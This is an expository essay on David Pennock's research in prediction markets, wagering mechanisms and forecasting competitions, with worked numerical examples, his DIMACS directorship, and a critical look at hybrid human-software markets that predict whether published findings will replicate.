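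Giberson, in *At the Intersection of Prediction Markets and Basketball Tournaments*, shows why this matters with a four-player tournament decided by fair coin tosses. A plays B, C plays D, and the winners meet. Each player has a 25% chance of winning the tournament. If you learn that B is certain to lose to A, A's chance should rise to 50%. But in a market with only four securities, one for each possible champion, selling B down to zero raises each of the others to 33%. A trader must also buy A to bring it to 50%. In the combinatorial market, the trader can bet directly that A wins the first game. That removes the four brackets where B wins that game and raises A's price to 50 cents in one step.

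This method can't price even some simple bets, such as one that two particular teams will both reach the semi-finals, because that bet links separate branches of the bracket.

### Giving up exact prices

Yahoo's Predictalot, which opened for the 2010 college tournament, accepted such bets by estimating the prices. Pennock led the team, which included Reeves and Abe Othman. People bet virtual points on almost anything, including that the seeds of the last four teams would add up to a prime number.

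Predictalot used importance sampling to run the LMSR. The program generated a sample of brackets, gave more weight to those that earlier bets had made more likely, and estimated a new bet's price from the weighted share of brackets in which it won. Simple random sampling estimates the odds of unlikely events poorly, because a one-in-a-million event will usually not appear in 10,000 brackets. Importance sampling reduces this problem by sampling the relevant outcomes more often.

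Pennock described the market's loss as bounded, but the proof assumes exact prices. A trader who could spot sampling errors in the prices could trade against them repeatedly. Hanson had warned in 2003 that errors in calculating probabilities could turn a market maker into a "money pump". The risk was tolerable because the market used virtual points.

In 2012 Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock proposed a compromise in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*. The market maker runs many small markets, each easy to price, and checks for contradictions between them.

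Suppose "Obama wins Ohio" is priced at 60 cents, "Obama wins Florida" at 70 cents, and "Obama wins both" at 20 cents. These prices are inconsistent, because the probability that he wins both has to be at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3. Somebody who bought "both" for 20 cents, "not Ohio" for 40 and "not Florida" for 30 would spend 90 cents and get back at least $1 whatever happened. The market maker makes this trade itself, which pushes the prices towards consistency. Since the trade can't lose money, it doesn't increase the market maker's maximum loss.

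The program checks for only certain kinds of contradictions, because searching for all of them would bring back the original difficulty. As a result, some information does not spread between related bets. Dudík and his coauthors tested the method on hundreds of thousands of survey predictions about the 2008 presidential election and found that it combined information more completely than separate markets did.

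They then built a public version with Rothschild for the 2012 elections. In May 2012, Pennock's *The Wisdom of Crowds, Delivered to the Masses* described a planned game with over a quadrillion outcomes, in which people could bet on "a path of blue from Canada to Mexico". The finished market helped users build any of millions of predictions about races for president, Senate and governor. It also estimated how the result in one state depended on the result in another, which polls rarely do.

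Chayes wrote that Rothschild's prediction engine, made with Pennock and Dudík, got every state right on election night except Florida. This more widely reported result was good, but it provides little evidence about this market because most states are easy to predict. Only Indiana and North Carolina had changed sides since 2008, so a forecast that repeated the 2008 results would have missed just two states. Counting correct winners also does not measure the accuracy of the conditional estimates, which were the reason for building a combinatorial market.

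### Who started the field?

The Rutgers RAD Collaboratory says that Pennock "initiated the fields of combinatorial prediction markets and truthful wagering mechanisms". This gives him too much credit for combinatorial markets. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* also appeared in 2003, a few months before the paper on logical formulas. It proposed using the LMSR to let people bet on every combination of a set of variables. Giberson also credits Hanson with suggesting that a Bayesian network could handle a tournament, and Midas Oracle described Predictalot as combinatorial prediction markets "a la Robin Hanson".

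In 1996, Pennock and Wellman designed an economy that already included securities on combinations of events, though only simulated agents traded them. Pennock and his coauthors also did much of the research into which combinatorial markets a computer can run. It is fair to call him one of the field's founders, though the market maker came mainly from Hanson.

### Wagers that reward honest forecasts

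In *Designing Markets for Prediction*, Chen and Pennock (2010) call prediction markets the best-known type of "prediction mechanism". Pennock also worked on a simpler type, the wagering mechanism, in which people each put down some money and a probability, and the pot is divided according to accuracy. Participants don't have to follow a price or decide when to trade.

Lambert, Langford, Vaughan, Chen, Reeves, Yoav Shoham and Pennock introduced their version in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (2008). Each forecast p receives a score, for example 1 − (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The payout is

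stake × (1 + own score − average score),

where the average gives more weight to larger stakes.

Suppose two people stake $1 each, with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.5, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.96 and 0.75, which average 0.855. The payouts are 1 + 0.96 − 0.855 = $1.105 and 1 + 0.75 − 0.855 = $0.895. They add up to $2, so the organiser neither gains nor loses. If the event doesn't happen, the payouts are $0.805 and $1.195.

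Reporting honestly maximizes your expected payout because the score is a proper scoring rule. Your own score also raises the average, but by less than it raises your payout, so you still want the highest expected score. You also gain nothing by splitting your stake among several false identities. In a 2015 article, Lambert and his coauthors proved that the version with this squared-error score is essentially the only one with this property and a few other natural ones.

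"Initiated" is again a little strong, because Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak had published a self-financing rule in 2004 in which each forecaster's payment depends on how their score compares with everyone else's. The 2008 paper added stakes of different sizes and the analysis of which rules are possible.

The mechanism also has two weaknesses, which Pennock helped to identify. In 2014 he, Chen, Nikhil Devanur and Vaughan showed that it allows a guaranteed profit. If a third person joins the example with $1 and a forecast of 0.65, halfway between the others, that person receives $1.015 whether or not the event happens. The profit comes from the disagreement between the other two people, and earning it requires no knowledge of the event. The four researchers designed alternatives in which the organiser keeps this profit.

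The other weakness is that little money changes hands. In the two-person example, each bettor put down a dollar and the loser lost at most 19.5 cents, although both would willingly have bet more. In 2017 Rupert Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan proved that no wagering mechanism can use up all opportunities for mutually acceptable bets while also keeping people honest, never making them worse off in expectation, and never costing the organiser money. Their "double clinching auction" meets all of these aims except the first, and in simulations with data from real forecasting contests it came much closer to using up the opportunities than earlier mechanisms that kept people honest.

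### How much do markets add?

All this design work assumes that better markets are worth having. In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Goel, Reeves, Watts and Pennock compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting events and on films. The markets were usually more accurate, but by a surprisingly small margin.

Watts gives the American football figures in his 2011 book *Everything Is Obvious*. The Las Vegas betting market was the most accurate method. The least accurate, a rule that gave the home team a 58% chance of winning each game, was only about three percentage points worse. A model that added the teams' recent records came even closer to the market. When the researchers used both the model and the market to predict the margin of victory, the average errors differed by less than a tenth of a point.

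How small this looks depends partly on the measure. Football is so unpredictable that even an excellent forecaster makes large errors, which limits how much anyone can improve on a crude rule. In the play-money study, TradeSports favourites won only seven percentage points more often than home teams, which won 58% of the time. A three-point advantage can also be worth a lot to someone who makes thousands of bets.

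A stronger reply from defenders of markets is that markets have the least to add in sport and films. Both have long records of similar events, so a statistician can find out which two or three facts matter. Nobody has such records for a new war or an unfamiliar technology. A market can also be useful before anyone knows which model to trust, because people with good models can profit by correcting the price.

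This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that markets do well on unusual questions, where there are also fewer results to check them against. Goel and his coauthors concluded that organisations should weigh a market's cost against "potentially modest benefits". That is good advice for a company that could run a poll or fit a simple model in an afternoon.

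## Directing DIMACS at Rutgers, since 2020

DIMACS opened in 1989 with money from the US National Science Foundation, after winning a nationwide competition. It supports research and teaching in theoretical computer science and in discrete mathematics, the study of separate objects such as networks and schedules. While still at Microsoft, Pennock gave a joint talk about the centre with Fred Roberts, one of its earlier directors. The centre then had 14 partner institutions and 350 affiliated scientists, according to Roberts and Pennock's *A Short Introduction to DIMACS & DIMACS and MSR-NYC*.

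Pennock became a member of DIMACS soon after he started at NEC in 1999. By January 2018 he was on the executive committee and Rebecca Wright was director. Wright is the last known director before Pennock took over in January 2020, though someone else may have run the centre in 2019. According to DIMACS, the director and the executive committee approve the topics of workshops and of longer programmes, each called a "special focus". The director also sets the budget for visiting researchers and helps choose the committee that selects undergraduates for summer research.

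In August 2026 DIMACS still listed Pennock as director. The deputy director was Lirong Xia, who works on artificial intelligence and on methods of group decision-making.

### Plans for the centre

In *DIMACS 2020 and Beyond*, Pennock (2020) promised "an increasing emphasis on artificial intelligence", including the theory of machine learning and the ethics of AI. He expected AI's impact to be comparable to the smartphone's. He thought that technology "improves life on average" and that it was crucial to spread the gains broadly and fairly. No statement by him on AI risk or timelines has been found.

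The first new DIMACS programme Pennock helped to launch was a special focus in his own field. It opened in April 2021 with an online workshop on forecasting, which he organised with Raf Frongillo and Bo Waggoner of the University of Colorado. In October 2023 the centre held a workshop on large language models and game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour. Participants discussed what each field could contribute to the other.

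Pennock had also promised to put students and young researchers first. Rutgers lists him as co-investigator on two undergraduate research grants led by Lazaros Gallos, one for 2022 to 2025 and the other for 2025 to 2028. In 2021 the Simons Foundation agreed to pay for four postdoctoral researchers over three years.

There is less work to report on the ethics of AI, though Pennock published a paper in 2024 with Almuzaini and Singh on keeping automated analysis of web content accurate and fair as the data change. The centre also continued to work on its older subjects, including through a programme on the limits of efficient computation that ran until the summer of 2024.

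### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

Much of Pennock's recent research is about how to keep forecasters honest when the rewards are more complicated than a simple payment. A proper scoring rule does this if the organiser pays everyone according to their score, but most contests instead give a prize to whoever scores highest.

Suppose Ann thinks an event has a probability of 0.8 and expects Bob, her only rival, to report 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she beats him only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning the prize. If she reports 0.95, she beats him if the event happens, and her chance rises to 80%.

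Some contestants do think this way. Kaggle, a website for data science contests, interviewed the winner of its 2017 college basketball competition. He had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that the best forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting more moderate probabilities than they believe, rather than exaggerating, however many events there are. It also shows that two contestants will be nearly honest if they are uncertain enough about the events and about which contestant is better.

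Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proposed choosing the winner by a weighted lottery. Pennock was one of the five authors and still worked at Microsoft. In the longer version, Witkowski and colleagues (2021) give each of n contestants this chance of winning on a single event:

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The scores come from a proper scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as the squared-error score used in the wagering mechanism. Ann's report changes only her own score, so she has the best chance of winning when she maximizes her expected score, which she does by reporting her true belief. Reporting 0.8 gives her a 48.5% chance if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't, or 50.5% on average by her own beliefs. Reporting 0.95 would reduce her average chance to 49.4%.

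Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule without randomness can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many possible winners, so under such a rule some changes to a report can't affect the result.

The drawback is that luck largely decides who wins. With 100 contestants, nobody's chance can exceed 2%, even if one forecaster is perfect and the rest are hopeless. The researchers proved that for one event and two contestants, under mild conditions, no other rule that encourages honest forecasts gives the better forecaster a higher chance of winning.

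With several events, the organiser can run a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but this can be very slow. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.8, and Ann always says 0.8 while Bob says 0.9. Ann wins each lottery with probability 0.505, and needs about 27,000 events for a 95% chance of the prize. Adding up the scores would need only about 170 events if both reported honestly. Organisers have mostly kept the old rule, and the number of events the lotteries need may be one reason.

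The version with many lotteries also guarantees honesty only if forecasters think that learning about one event tells them nothing about the others. This is unrealistic for, say, the results of one election in 50 states. Linked events provide less evidence about who is the better forecaster, and if every event has the same outcome as the first, the others provide none.

*A Truthful and Accurate Forecasting Competition Mechanism on Bayesian Network Structured Events* (Lau, Pennock and Schoepflin, 2025) extends the work to events linked in a Bayesian network, the tool Pennock used in his thesis. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, by other researchers, instead limits how widely the correlations spread and proves that contestants will be approximately honest.

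### Questions that nobody can check

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) uses lotteries for questions whose answers nobody can check, or can check only at great expense. AI companies, for example, ask people which chatbot reply they prefer. Peer prediction scores people by comparing their answers with other people's, and existing methods make honesty the best way to maximise the expected score. That isn't enough if the company pays a bonus only above a certain score. For example, one existing method gives more points for agreeing on a rare answer. If 10% of people give that answer, someone who always gives it will get the top score on 10% of questions. An honest person would get the top score less often, despite having a higher average score.

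Zhang and colleagues want honesty to give workers the best chance of reaching the cutoff score, wherever the company sets it. Turning each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize achieves this, but the added luck makes it harder to tell careful work from careless work. Holding a separate lottery for each group of questions recovers some of the lost precision. For yes/no questions they propose "enforced agreement", which sets the number of yes answers in advance and randomly flips any surplus, so nobody gains by overusing the more common answer. In most of their tests, it distinguished careful from careless work better than other methods with the same guarantee. The guarantee assumes that people's honest answers tend to agree, and it doesn't cover questions with three or more possible answers.

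### Software that bets on science

The Rutgers RAD Collaboratory says Pennock designs markets that "combine human and artificial intelligence". The clearest examples come from a project with researchers at Pennsylvania State University, including C. Lee Giles, his former colleague at NEC. The project's markets predict whether a published finding in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate, that is, whether a new study using similar methods will get the same result.

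A program extracts 41 features from each paper, such as its reported statistics, its number of authors and its funding. Each software trader represents a past paper whose replication result is known, and it bets that a new paper will have the same result. It trades only on papers similar enough to its own. The LMSR sets the prices. During training, traders that make money produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

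The team presented this system in 2022 in *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (2021). They tested it on findings that earlier projects had tried to replicate. Because the traders ignore unfamiliar papers, the market left some findings unscored. A tool that gives no score when it lacks relevant evidence can still be useful, but the papers it does score may be the easiest to judge.

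Adding people was a way to fill these gaps. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023) describes 12 markets in which small groups of graduate students traded alongside the software. The software alone had made no trades in five of the 12. When the students joined, it traded in four of those five, because their bets moved the prices.

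The average gap between the final price and the outcome, counting replication as 1 and failure as 0, was 0.497 with people and 0.552 without. The difference wasn't statistically significant. A market stuck at 50 cents would have had a gap of 0.500, so even the hybrid was barely better than that. The hybrid predicted the right result for six papers, while guessing that all 12 would replicate would have been right for nine.

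A larger test followed in April 2023. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues reported the results in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). They trained the software on 402 replication results and tested it on 30 others, five in each of six fields. Ninety-seven researchers traded for 12 hours on papers in their own fields. In three fields, the team also ran markets with people only.

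| Field | Hybrid | Software only | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 0.386 | 0.480 | – |
| Economics | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.414 |
| Sociology | 0.424 | 0.472 | 0.536 |
| Education | 0.488 | 0.458 | – |
| Marketing | 0.490 | 0.430 | – |
| Psychology | 0.523 | 0.528 | 0.378 |

The table shows the average gap between price and outcome, so lower is better. The hybrid did worse than the software in marketing and education, and much worse than people in psychology, so Chakravorti and colleagues are too generous in concluding that hybrid markets "consistently matched or outperformed" the alternatives. Five papers per field are too few to show which method suits which field.

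The individual prices are more discouraging. The software put every one of the 30 papers between 61 and 76 cents, so it predicted that all of them would replicate, and 17 did. Its average price was 67 cents for the papers that replicated and 66 cents for those that didn't, so its prices hardly distinguished between them. The hybrid did slightly better on this measure, with averages of 67 and 62 cents, but it predicted only 16 results correctly. In the 15 markets that all three groups traded, people alone got nine right, the software eight and the hybrid seven.

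The measure in the table is flawed because it isn't a proper scoring rule and favours extreme prices. Pricing every paper at a full dollar would have given an average gap of 0.433, smaller than the hybrid's 0.454 over all 30 papers. Squared error, which is a proper scoring rule, is 0.249 for the software and 0.246 for the hybrid, compared with 0.250 for a constant price of 50 cents.

The experiment shows that a market can't make up for traders who know very little. The traders were simple programs from early 2023 that used 41 numbers per paper, so the results don't show that AI is bad at judging research. Current language models can read the whole text, and Chakravorti and colleagues cite research in which groups of language models forecast about as well as human crowds.

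### Market makers and commercial exchanges

Trading on commercial prediction markets rose from under $16 billion in 2024 to almost $64 billion in 2025, according to Columbia Law School's *Betting on the Future*. Kalshi and Polymarket handled about $24 billion in April 2026 alone. No public comment by Pennock on these exchanges has turned up.

His recent work on market makers is more closely related to cryptocurrency exchanges. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a design that Chen and Pennock introduced in 2007. Uniswap, which has handled over $3 trillion in trades, uses a simple version of this design. Pennock and his coauthors presented the paper at a conference in Cyprus in May 2026.

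With the LMSR, the organiser's maximum loss grows with the number of outcomes. In this design it stays at a fixed sum, C₀. If q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of securities sold on two outcomes, the market maker chooses C so that

(C − q₁) × (C − q₂) = C₀²,

and a trader pays the change in C. With C₀ = $100, buying 100 securities on the first outcome costs $61.80 and raises its price from 50 to 72 cents. The same rule works for any number of outcomes, so a market can add new ones after trading has begun without increasing the maximum loss. In exchange, the organiser gives up an advantage of the LMSR, under which a bet on A given B leaves the price of B unchanged.

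The new paper proves that exact pricing is #P-hard for this design too, even if people bet only on pairs of events. It also gives a fast method for approximating the true price as closely as desired, with high probability. The method requires the largest number of securities sold on any outcome and the number of outcomes that share that maximum. Finding these numbers may be slow in general, but it is fast for bets that a quantity will fall within a range, such as a share price between $50 and $60. These bets resemble financial options, for which Pennock had designed another market in 2024 with Wang, David Rothschild and Nikhil Devanur.
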